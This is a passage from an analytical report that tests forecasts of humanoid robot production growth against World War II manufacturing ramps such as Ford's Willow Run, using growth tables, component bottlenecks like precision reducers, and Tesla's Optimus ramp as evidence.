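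Weight is a poor guide to what a factory can make. In 1944 American plants produced 1.1 billion pounds of airframe, about the weight of 330,000 of the cars in Todd's calculation. American companies had made several million cars a year before the war. The comparison is loose, since by 1944 they were also making tanks, trucks and engines. But a forecast of aircraft output based on car tonnage would have been much too high, because a pound of bomber took far more work than a pound of car.

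Robots currently cost far more per kilogram than cars. Shulman puts the car industry's revenue at over $2 trillion a year, or about $22 per kilogram of car. A $100,000 humanoid costs $1,250 per kilogram, and a $10,000 one would still cost $125. The car industry's whole annual revenue would buy 200 million robots at $10,000 each. It would buy a billion only if the price fell to $2,000, which Todd considers plausible in the long run, partly because a humanoid needs only about a tenth of a car's materials. The weight calculation therefore works only if robots end up costing about as much per kilogram as cars.

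Todd assumes that costs fall 20 percent with each doubling of production, within a range of 5 to 40 percent across industries. Wartime data suggest a slower fall. After separating the effect of experience from the passage of time, Lafond and colleagues found learning rates of 14 percent for labor hours and 7 percent for War Department contract prices. Over the ten doublings that take Todd's robot from $100,000 to $10,000, those rates would lower its cost only to $22,000 or $48,000, and a five-year program leaves little time for the savings that come with time rather than experience. Recent robot prices are more favorable to Todd's assumption. Denain and Rivière report that Chinese makers of four-legged robots have cut prices by more than 90 percent relative to the American company Boston Dynamics, even though the world made only about 81,000 such robots in 2025.

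Parts are a harder problem than price. A commenter on Todd's piece argued that the factory is very rarely the bottleneck, because a car plant depends on several layers of suppliers, and that robots need finer tolerances than cars. Todd also wondered whether a component such as a sensor might run short. Denain and Rivière identify the scarcest parts as precision reducers, gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The humanoid in their calculation uses six planetary reducers, the type used in load-bearing joints such as the thighs. The world makes about three million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if nobody else buys any. A billion humanoids would need six billion, or 2,000 times present annual output, and converting car assembly lines would not supply them.

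The reader's guess that scaling up would take 20 years may be too pessimistic, because reducers need accuracy to thousandths of a millimeter but don't need the clean rooms that computer chips do. However, Todd's calculation counts machines, and the wartime car companies found that few of their tools suited the new work. They contributed people and experience more than machines.

### Tenfold growth every year

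Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied to Todd with an estimate for a world in which people run everything and want humanoid robots as badly as governments wanted weapons in the war. In his reading of the record, combat aircraft output grew tenfold over one to two years, then roughly doubled each year. He suggested that robot output might therefore grow about tenfold a year for a couple of years, and perhaps go from 10,000 to a billion in five years. He called these wild guesses.

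Kokotajlo's account of the war is about right if the tenfold rise in aircraft production took two years. Between 1940 and 1942, the number of military aircraft produced rose eightfold and their total airframe weight 13-fold. But robot output that followed the same path would fall far short of a billion. It would rise from 10,000 to 100,000 in two years and then double annually, reaching 800,000 at the end of the fifth year. Even if the tenfold rise took only one year, output would reach 1.6 million. To reach a billion, it would have to rise tenfold every year for five years, but in Kokotajlo's account the growth in aircraft production slowed after the second year.

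Going from 10,000 to a billion robots in five years takes almost 17 doublings, or one every 3.6 months. The weight of airframes produced took about six months to double even in 1941, its best year. Todd answered that war production had not quite matched tenfold annual growth for five years. In fact it fell far short. Airframe weight grew 45-fold from 1940 to 1944, while tenfold annual growth would have increased it 10,000-fold.

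Todd's piece also gives a slower estimate, which assumes that car factories are of no use. If robot output doubled every year, it would take 17 years to reach a billion. Tesla's car output at least doubled in many years, and the number of American military aircraft grew at the same yearly doubling rate between 1940 and 1944. The aircraft record therefore supports Todd's slow case better than the fast one, though that wartime growth lasted only four years.

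### Three years to a bomber an hour

Kokotajlo also co-wrote *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). The scenario's discussion of how fast a robot economy might grow mentions the war only in general terms, saying that countries converted car factories to make planes and tanks and redirected raw materials and transport. It gives no figure for bomber production, but Astral Codex Ten's companion essay says Willow Run was producing a bomber an hour three years after the government's request.

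The claim is roughly accurate, since Ford took 38 months, but the plant reached that rate only in its best month, and only if working hours alone are counted. Other accounts are less precise. A photo caption in Air Force Magazine puts the plant's output at 500 B-24s a month at one point, which could be right only if the figure includes kits.

The essay is less accurate in offering Willow Run as the most famous example of converting civilian industry. Ford built the plant on farmland and made nearly all its tools from scratch. It converted only its engineers, managers and habits of production. A true conversion can be quicker. Denain and Rivière cite Ford's plant in Louisville, Kentucky, which recently switched from gasoline to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. But that plant was still making vehicles, and a car plant that began making humanoids would be attempting something closer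 to Ford's move from cars to bombers.

Astral Codex Ten also argues that an AI company could easily get factories, because OpenAI was already worth more in 2025 than all the American car companies except Tesla combined, and could buy Ford. In 1941, Ford had its own factories and the government's money, and it still took 19 months to deliver its first bomber. Buying existing factories would save a robot maker some construction, but it would still need to get the tools for making robots.

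Three years is also how long one plant took. *AI 2027* has factories making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. That would require many plants to ramp up at once, with superintelligent managers converting them about five times as fast as factories were converted in wartime. Not all proponents expect such speed. Forethought writes that it will take years to produce millions of humanoid robots even after someone develops a perfect one.

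### Growth before and after a shock

Denain and Rivière use the war most carefully. They exclude robots that build robots and assume that ordinary engineers, managers and workers run the expansion. They then ask how much faster production grew after a sudden rise in demand, using four cases from the Second World War and two from the war in Ukraine. The table gives their growth figures as multiples of the previous year's output. The last three columns are calculated from those figures.

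| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Acceleration | Doubling time after | Years to grow 100,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months | 11 |
| US tanks | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months | 8 |
| Soviet tanks | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months | 18 |
| US synthetic rubber | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5 months | 7 |
| Small drones, worldwide (Ukraine war) | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months | 41 |
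| US and EU artillery shells (Ukraine war) | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months | 22 |

The last column shows how long each industry would take to grow 100,000-fold, the increase needed to go from 10,000 robots to a billion. None would do it in five years, and none kept growing at these rates for the full time shown.

Denain and Rivière infer from the cases they call most comparable that a demand shock multiplies yearly growth by 1.4 to 2.2. That range leaves out the fastest case, synthetic rubber, and the slowest, drones. Leaving out rubber is sensible because a product that starts near zero can grow at almost any rate. Willow Run's acceptances rose 54-fold between 1942 and 1943, which would be a poor basis for forecasting an industry's growth. Leaving out drones is harder to justify. Ukraine's makers began in small workshops and reached more than two million drones a year, yet worldwide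 growth hardly changed, probably because world output was already large.

They apply the range to a scenario in which the shock comes at the end of 2027. They expect humanoid output to be about 200,000 a year by then, up from roughly 16,000 in 2025, and to be doubling every nine months, which is growth of 2.5 times a year. Three years later,

output = 200,000 × (2.5 × acceleration)³

An acceleration of 1.4 gives about nine million humanoids a year, and one of 2.2 gives about 34 million. Denain and Rivière report this range as roughly 10 to 30 million by the end of 2030.

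Much of that total does not depend on the wartime precedent, since the same formula gives about three million with no shock. The starting trend is also a guess. Humanoid output has recently doubled every six months, and if that continued, the world would make around 75 million in 2031 without any shock. Denain and Rivière regard this trend as anomalous because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing, so they assume a slower one. That choice affects the forecast about as much as the choice of wartime precedent.

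Multiplying a trend by an acceleration also produces growth that no wartime industry achieved. At the upper end, humanoid output would grow about 5.5-fold a year for three years, faster than any case in the table, including rubber. American tanks are the only industry in the table that was already growing that quickly before the shock.

A more cautious method would apply to robots the growth rates that wartime industries reached. Starting from 200,000 humanoids, three years of growth would lead to 1.4 million at the rate of Soviet tanks, 4.4 million at the rate of American fighters, and about 18 million at the rate of American tanks. The range is wide, but its middle is well below Denain and Rivière's.

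Denain and Rivière's figures for four-legged robots support the same conclusion. These robots have a larger market and a steadier trend than humanoids, so the method should work better for them. It gives 15 to 60 million a year by the end of 2030. When Denain and Rivière work upward from factories and components instead, their central estimate is 8 to 15 million, and they consider 20 million close to the limit.

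The forecasters say it is unclear whether robot production would grow faster or slower than production did in the wartime cases. Machines that could replace much of the world's manual labor would be worth far more than any product in the table, so manufacturers would have stronger reasons to remove bottlenecks. But wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made, while a robot maker today would have to outbid car companies for their plants, workers and suppliers.

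### What growth rates leave out

Growth figures for an industry that is already producing hide how long new plants take to start up. In 1942, Consolidated's deliveries kept national B-24 output rising while Ford was still making its tools. The wartime industries were also expanding production of designs that were largely finished.

Today's humanoid makers have less of both advantages. Most of their robots cannot do much useful work, so a breakthrough might create demand for a different machine. If that machine needed new tools, as Boeing's redesigned B-17 did, existing output would be a poor starting point.

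Denain and Rivière recognize that a growth rate leaves out the time spent building factories, and their second method accounts for it. They estimate that a new factory takes six to nine months to build in China when money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Retrofitting a car plant in the United States takes six to ten months. Most of 2028 would therefore go into building capacity, leaving about two years of full-speed production. If humanoid output stayed at 200,000 for that year and then grew as fast as American wartime fighter production, it would reach 1.6 million by the end of 2030. If it grew as fast as tank production, it would reach four million.

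Even this may be generous. The Chinese figure relies on Tesla's Shanghai plant, which went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. That is less than half the time Ford took at Willow Run, and good evidence that modern companies can build faster. But the eight months cover only the time to the first unit, after which Willow Run needed another 16 to 19 months to reach its targets. Tesla was also already making the same car in California, whereas a company starting on a capable humanoid would be learning to make the product and run the plant at the same time.

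The estimate of the factory space needed has a similar weakness. Denain and Rivière calculate that making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. They base this on RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot factory run by the robot maker Agility, and assume it makes 60 percent of its target of 10,000 robots a year. But RoboFab currently makes between 150 and 500 a year, at most a twentieth of the target. Weak demand may explain some of the gap, so its current output doesn't show what it could make at full speed.

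Agility plans to employ 500 workers at the same factory. With as many workers per square foot, 110 million square feet would need nearly 800,000 people, not far below the 939,000 who worked in American airframe plants in 1943. Denain and Rivière expect big plants to use labor better and assume 40,000 to 120,000 workers, based on battery and car factories. That would be one to three times Willow Run's peak workforce, spread over 20 sites, and they think companies could train most of the workers during construction. Early staffing plans can be too high or too low, and Sorensen's first estimate for Willow Run was more than twice its peak workforce.

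Reducers limit output in this second method. Existing expansion plans should quadruple reducer production by 2030, enough for about two million humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think a demand shock could raise output 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million. Wartime suppliers seldom grew that much. American aluminum capacity rose sevenfold between 1939 and 1943, and a sevenfold rise in reducers would support 3.5 million humanoids. Machine-tool output did rise about 50-fold, but from a Depression low, when much of the industry's capacity was idle. Reducer makers may grow more than the aluminum companies did, because they start from a small base and many of them work close to their customers in Chinese manufacturing clusters. Output of other parts would also have to grow. Present output of torque sensors would support only 1.25 million humanoids, as would that of high-resolution encoders,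 which measure a joint's position.

More capable robots would need more of these parts. Shulman told Patel that hands are probably the scarcest part of a robot, because companies make them in very small runs. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators, the units that drive its joints, in each hand. If other makers adopted similar hands, each robot could need at least three times as many reducers. Denain and Rivière point out that warehouse work does not need such hands, and that better software has let robots do precise jobs with simple grippers. But Todd's demand for a billion robots a year assumes machines that can truly substitute for people, which may be the hardest to make in quantity.

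Denain and Rivière conclude that 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable after a shock in late 2027. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, and think that more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Even 1.5 million would be 94 times the 16,000 made in 2025, so output would have to multiply by about 2.5 each year, close to the growth of American airframe weight between 1940 and 1944. Reaching 10 million would mean multiplying output by 3.6 each year, faster than the aircraft industry managed, and would still be only a hundredth of Todd's billion.

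## Would capable AI and robots remove the delays of the 1940s?

Denain and Rivière's forecast leaves out help from AI managers or robot workers. How much they would have sped up Ford depends on what caused each delay. Some delays came from a shortage of expertise or labor, which AI and robots could supply. Others came from a shortage of machines, or from faults that nobody could find until crews had flown the aircraft.

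### How large a speed-up forecasters expect

Todd guesses that a scale-up with help from superintelligence could run 2 to 10 times as fast as past ones. AI systems would manage the construction of factories, and the first capable humanoids would build more of them around the clock. Kokotajlo guessed that people alone might take five years to reach a billion robots a year, and he thinks superintelligence could do it in about one. Todd found that speed-up plausible.

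The assumed human pace matters as much as the speed-up. Kokotajlo's five years would be faster than any wartime industry managed. A speed-up of 2 to 10 times would shorten Todd's slower case of 17 years to between 20 months and eight and a half years.

In Forethought's research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar use economic data to estimate AI's effect on physical output. They first consider a world with capable AI but few robots, in which workers carry cameras and AI advises each of them in real time. They expect each worker to produce about twice as much, because the best manual workers produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. They add a threefold gain from better-run organizations, because the top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, and a twofold gain from office workers moving into manual jobs. Together these gains would raise physical output about tenfold.

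Without the extra workers, the gain is sixfold. American aircraft makers raised output per worker 2.6 times between July 1941 and July 1944, with urgent orders and methods new to them. A sixfold gain is possible, but part of a top firm's lead comes from better machines, which good advice cannot supply, so Davidson and Hadshar use a lower estimate for firms than they otherwise would.

### Why a robot economy might double in a year

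Once robots can do all manual work, growth depends on how quickly machines can make more machines. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that speed in two ways.

In 2022 American factories added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (the source's note gives these figures in billions, evidently by mistake). By one estimate, if all that output went into new factories, the stock of factories would double in about two years. Construction time would lengthen this a little. Robots would also have to replace labor, which makes up roughly half the cost, but Davidson and Hadshar expect running factories day and night to more than make up for that. They think better management by AI could then cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

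The other estimate is how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours at twice the average productivity would do about $240,000 worth of work a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar consider five months too short. The $100,000 price assumes a factory's cost is spread over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots doubled every year, each new factory would have to recover its cost in about one year, making that part of the price ten times higher. Doubling in five months would also mean building factories in weeks. They therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then shorten it to a year or less because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is included in the robot's price. They give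 this method less weight.

The appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years" for the first doublings, although the main text gives about one year. Either would be much faster than the most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots, which took six years.

Much of the difference between two years and one comes from an assumed gain from AI management, and the evidence for that gain is the gap between good and average firms today. The note treats construction time as a minor problem because determined companies have built factories in under a year. But Ford was using parts of Willow Run within five months of breaking ground and still took three years to reach a bomber an hour.

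### When only part of the work speeds up

AI would speed up some of the work of a ramp more than the rest. If the steps follow one another, the time that remains is

time with AI = time without AI × (1 − p + p ÷ s)

where p is the share of the ramp that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster that share goes. The table applies this to an imaginary plant that would need 36 months without AI.

| Share that AI speeds up | Months needed if that share goes 10 times faster | Overall speed-up | Months needed if that share takes no time |
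|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 19.8 | 1.8 times | 18 |
| Two thirds | 14.4 | 2.5 times | 12 |
| Nine tenths | 6.8 | 5.3 times | 3.6 |
| All of it | 3.6 | 10 times | 0 |

Reaching the top of Todd's range would require every step to go ten times faster, and a fivefold speed-up would require nearly nine tenths of the steps to go that fast. If a third of the work does not speed up, making the rest instantaneous instead of ten times faster saves only another 2.4 months.

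The stages of a real ramp overlap, so the gain could be smaller still. Ford's builders and toolmakers worked at the same time, and the toolmakers finished last, so the first bomber would not have come any sooner with a faster building crew.

### Which causes AI and robots could remove

The table gives a rough judgment for each cause of delay at Willow Run, assuming AI as good as the best engineers and robots as able as ordinary workers.

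| Cause of delay | Help from cheap expert thinking | Help from tireless robots | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing drawings | large | small | measuring a real aircraft |
| Designing dies and jigs | large | small | trying the tools out |
| Cutting the dies | moderate | moderate | hours on the machines |
| Machine-tool supply | small at first | small at first | making specialized machines |
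| Design changes | moderate | small | using the product |
| Recruiting and housing | small | large, once robots are plentiful | making the first robots |
| Training | large | large | gathering practice data |
| Management | large | small | decisions by owners and officials |
| Materials | small | moderate | opening mines and smelters |

Making drawings and designing tools was mostly mental work, and it took up much of 1941 and 1942. AI could do most of this work in days if it had good measurements. A commentary in Fortune (2026) predicts that AI will take over much of the programming of machine tools, and then process planning, setup and inspection, though it gives no figures and predicts that factories will still need machinists.

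Some of what Ford needed to know was only in the memories of Consolidated's foremen. In the debate with Cotra, Lee argues that such tacit knowledge could hold AI back. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that more capable systems will work out the rest by trial and error. Ford's experience supports Cotra's view, since its staff recovered most of the missing information in months by visiting San Diego and taking two bombers apart. However, a B-24 was much simpler than a chip factory.

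Management is also mostly thinking. Boeing's production planning staff grew almost 15-fold during the war, and companies everywhere struggled to find supervisors. AI managers could be copied as software, which would remove one of the longest-lasting wartime shortages. But they could not have made the government order bombers earlier or given Ford permission to assemble whole aircraft before October 1941.

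### Cutting steel

Robots can keep a milling machine running, but they do not make it cut faster. Two nine-hour shifts, six days a week, use 108 of the week's 168 hours. Assuming Ford's toolmakers kept those hours, running their machines without a break would have raised output by at most 56 percent.

Better planning could have saved about as much. Ford reportedly made 29,000 dies and used no more than 15,000, so perfect foresight would have nearly halved the work. Together, the two changes would have made the cutting about three times faster. In the 36-month illustration, that speedup would cut the slow third of the work from 12 months to four, and the whole ramp would take 6.4 months. That saves far more than any further improvement in design work could.

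Better planning can also reduce the number of steel dies a factory needs. An AI planner might have started with soft dies, which a foundry could make quickly, and ordered steel ones only for parts whose design had settled.

Machine tool deliveries are harder to speed up because toolmakers have to build the tools before factories can use them. Binder's longer analysis, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), puts current delivery times at a few weeks for standard machines and more than a year for some specialized ones. Smarter buyers would order sooner and design around scarce machines, but waits would shorten only when toolmakers expanded, as they did between 1940 and 1942.

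### Workers who need no housing

A robot needs no house, car or tires, and the company can copy what one robot has learned to all the others. Willow Run's employees worked 54 hours a week, so a robot that could do a person's job without a break would replace about three of them. Before allowing for charging and repairs, about 13,700 robots could have done the work of the plant's peak workforce of 42,506. That is most of the roughly 16,000 humanoid robots made worldwide in 2025.

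The shortage would be short-lived, at least in final assembly. Denain and Rivière expect plants making ten million humanoids a year to employ between 40,000 and 120,000 people. If those people work 40 hours a week, between 9,500 and 28,600 robots working around the clock could replace them. The same plants would make that many in about a day or less. Suppliers would need many more robots. Denain and Rivière expect robots to speed up robot production only after the first few waves, when enough capable ones are in use.

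Until then, factories would depend on human workers, and AI could teach them. If AI had brought every newcomer at Willow Run up to full speed immediately, the hypothetical plant described earlier would have recovered 7 to 14 percent of its labor. That would have been useful, but it would have offset only a small part of a 36-month delay.

Training robots also takes time. Tesla has no fleet of robots gathering data as its cars do, so it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 humanoids and have them practice tasks, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026). At 500 robots a week, building them would take between five and nine months. Tesla would therefore need a working robot production line before it could train robots this way to help run production lines.

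### Faults that appear only in use

AI could cut the office work behind each change to the B-24 to hours. But crews learned from combat what the bomber lacked, and faster drafting could not have helped them learn it sooner.

Robots have the same problem with wear. A company that runs 1,000 robots for a day can find a fault that occurs at random once in 1,000 robot-days, but not a gear that always fails after a month, because no gear has run that long. Engineers can overload parts to age them faster, and AI may get better at predicting failures, but engineers still have to check those predictions against real use. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* describes robot development as repeatedly building the machine and correcting small mistakes until the design can scale.

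Lee's main objection concerns repair, since a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week would be uneconomical, however many a factory could make. Lee also argues that for most tasks a simpler machine is cheaper and lasts longer. Lee expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a prototype that matches a person and 100 million or more affordable, easily repaired robots. Cotra thinks today's humanoids are limited more by their software than by their bodies, so better AI might make existing designs useful.

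Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, currently has both problems. Lambert reports that at Tesla's October 2026 earnings call, an engineer named the hand as one of the hardest parts and said that custom gears still raised reliability concerns. Chief executive Elon Musk said the AI and the durability also needed work. Tesla does not intend to sell the version it now builds, much as most of Ford's first bombers were fit only for training.

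### How quickly factories start today

People have already shortened construction without advanced AI. Tesla's Shanghai plant took eight months to reach trial production, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts its construction at 168 days, though Denain and Rivière say 10 to 12 months is more usual in China. Willow Run's first areas opened about as fast as the Shanghai plant went up, so construction is probably not where AI would save the most time on a new product.

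The best present-day comparison is Tesla's Optimus robot. According to Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026), Musk said in April 2026 that production would start in late July or August in Fremont, California, on the line that made the Model S and Model X until May. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) relays a report that output rose from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred in August. Managers hoped for a capacity of more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year, and eventually about 20,000 a week.

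The conversion was quick, but the ramp looks slow. Musk said in October that Tesla had installed most of a line for a million robots a year, but that reaching that rate would take at least another year because parts of the design were still changing. Tesla's written update that month called the operation an "Early Ramp" and gave no output target, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026). Musk's latest date for large-scale production, reported in December in EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026), is around the fourth quarter of 2027. If Tesla meets it, large-scale production will begin 17 to 20 months after the last Model S. Willow Run took about 32 months from groundbreaking to reach the government's target of 200 complete bombers a month.

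Reaching 20,000 a week by October 2027 would be remarkable. If the August rate was 500 a week, output would have to double about every two and a half months for 14 months. Willow Run's output doubled every six weeks in early 1943, but only for about three months. Musk has also been too optimistic about Optimus before, so the target is more likely to be reached late than early.

Musk attributes the slow ramp of Optimus to its number of new parts. In January, Fortune (2026) quoted a post in which he wrote that a ramp slows in proportion to its new parts and steps, and that early Optimus output would be "agonizingly slow". The robot has about 10,000 unique parts. Electrek reported that when an admirer suggested the delay was a clever strategy, Musk replied, "This is not like making a car," which undercuts Todd's comparison with car factories. Musk said on the second-quarter call that Optimus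 had no existing supply chain, according to The Next Web's *Musk says Optimus will be the hardest product Tesla has ever scaled*. In a transcript from AllMind, he explained that a maker of electric cars could at least buy wheels, mirrors and windshields from established suppliers.

Tesla's suppliers were reportedly struggling to keep up quality at volume, and some parts arrived at the line misaligned. A reader of Todd's essay expected such problems, and added that technicians would have to run and calibrate every finished robot before shipping it. If each robot spent a day on a test stand, a plant making 20,000 a week would need about 2,900 stands, so calibration would take up floor space but need not lengthen the ramp. Suppliers are a bigger problem because each has to ramp up its own production.

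None of this tests what superintelligence could do. Tesla also has little reason to hurry while its robots are of limited use, and it keeps most of them for testing and data collection. But the ramp shows how long a rich, experienced manufacturer now expects to need with an existing building and modern design software.

### The scarcest parts

China makes almost all the world's humanoid robots, and estimates of its output differ by a factor of two. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) lists three counts for the first half of 2026: 19,100 worldwide from Smart Analytics Global, more than 22,000 from Counterpoint Research, and more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone, according to a Chinese industry alliance. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports a higher count from another Chinese industry body. The industry bodies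 have an interest in large numbers, and the counts may use different definitions of a humanoid.

Counterpoint's figure is nearly four times that of a year earlier. That is a doubling about every six months, the same pace that Denain and Rivière found for 2022 to 2025. The largest maker, AgiBot, had built 20,000 humanoids by September. It told Global Times (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026) that making a working prototype, designing for mass production, and establishing supply chains and quality control are "entirely separate challenges".

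If that pace continued, precision reducers, the gears in a robot's joints, would soon run short. Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid contains 20 to 40 of them. In their calculation, each robot needs four cycloidal reducers, often in the elbows. The world makes about two million of those a year, enough for about 500,000 humanoids. The supply of planetary reducers sets the same limit. There are enough strain wave gears, used in wrists and fingers, for a million humanoids a year, enough planetary roller screws for 1.5 million and enough servo motors for 4.5 million. Cameras, bearings and batteries would not run short. All these limits assume that robot makers could buy the world's whole supply.

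If humanoid makers built 22,000 robots in the first half of 2026 and doubled output every six months, by the first half of 2028 they would need more reducers than the world now produces. Under their existing plans, reducer makers would double their output by then, which would postpone the shortage by about half a year. AI could help design joints that need fewer reducers. Robots could tend the machines that grind reducers, but those machines also take time to make and install.

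### Slow first factories, faster later ones

Delays matter less to long-run growth than to the first factories. In Binder's model, a fully automated economy grows at a continuous rate of 0.79 a year, doubling about every 10.5 months, if factories run around the clock and capital works as soon as it is ordered. With an average lag of about a month for equipment and six months for buildings, output doubles about every 13 months. A six-month average lag corresponds to about a year of construction, because builders buy materials gradually.

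Those lags include installation and commissioning but no long ramp like Willow Run's. If every new factory also took 18 months to climb steadily to its rated output, its capacity would arrive nine months late on average. In the delay formula from the start of the report, g = k × e^(−gL), this would raise the average delay L to just over a year. The economy would then double about every 17 months instead of 13, which is still faster than any economy has grown.

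To grow as fast as Binder's fastest-growing economy, the United States would first have to devote much more of its output to machinery and basic metals. Machinery would have to rise from 1.1 percent of output today to about 17 percent, and basic metals from 0.6 to 6.7 percent. Binder calculates that this shift would take several years with present manufacturing methods, and there would be few robots to help in those years.
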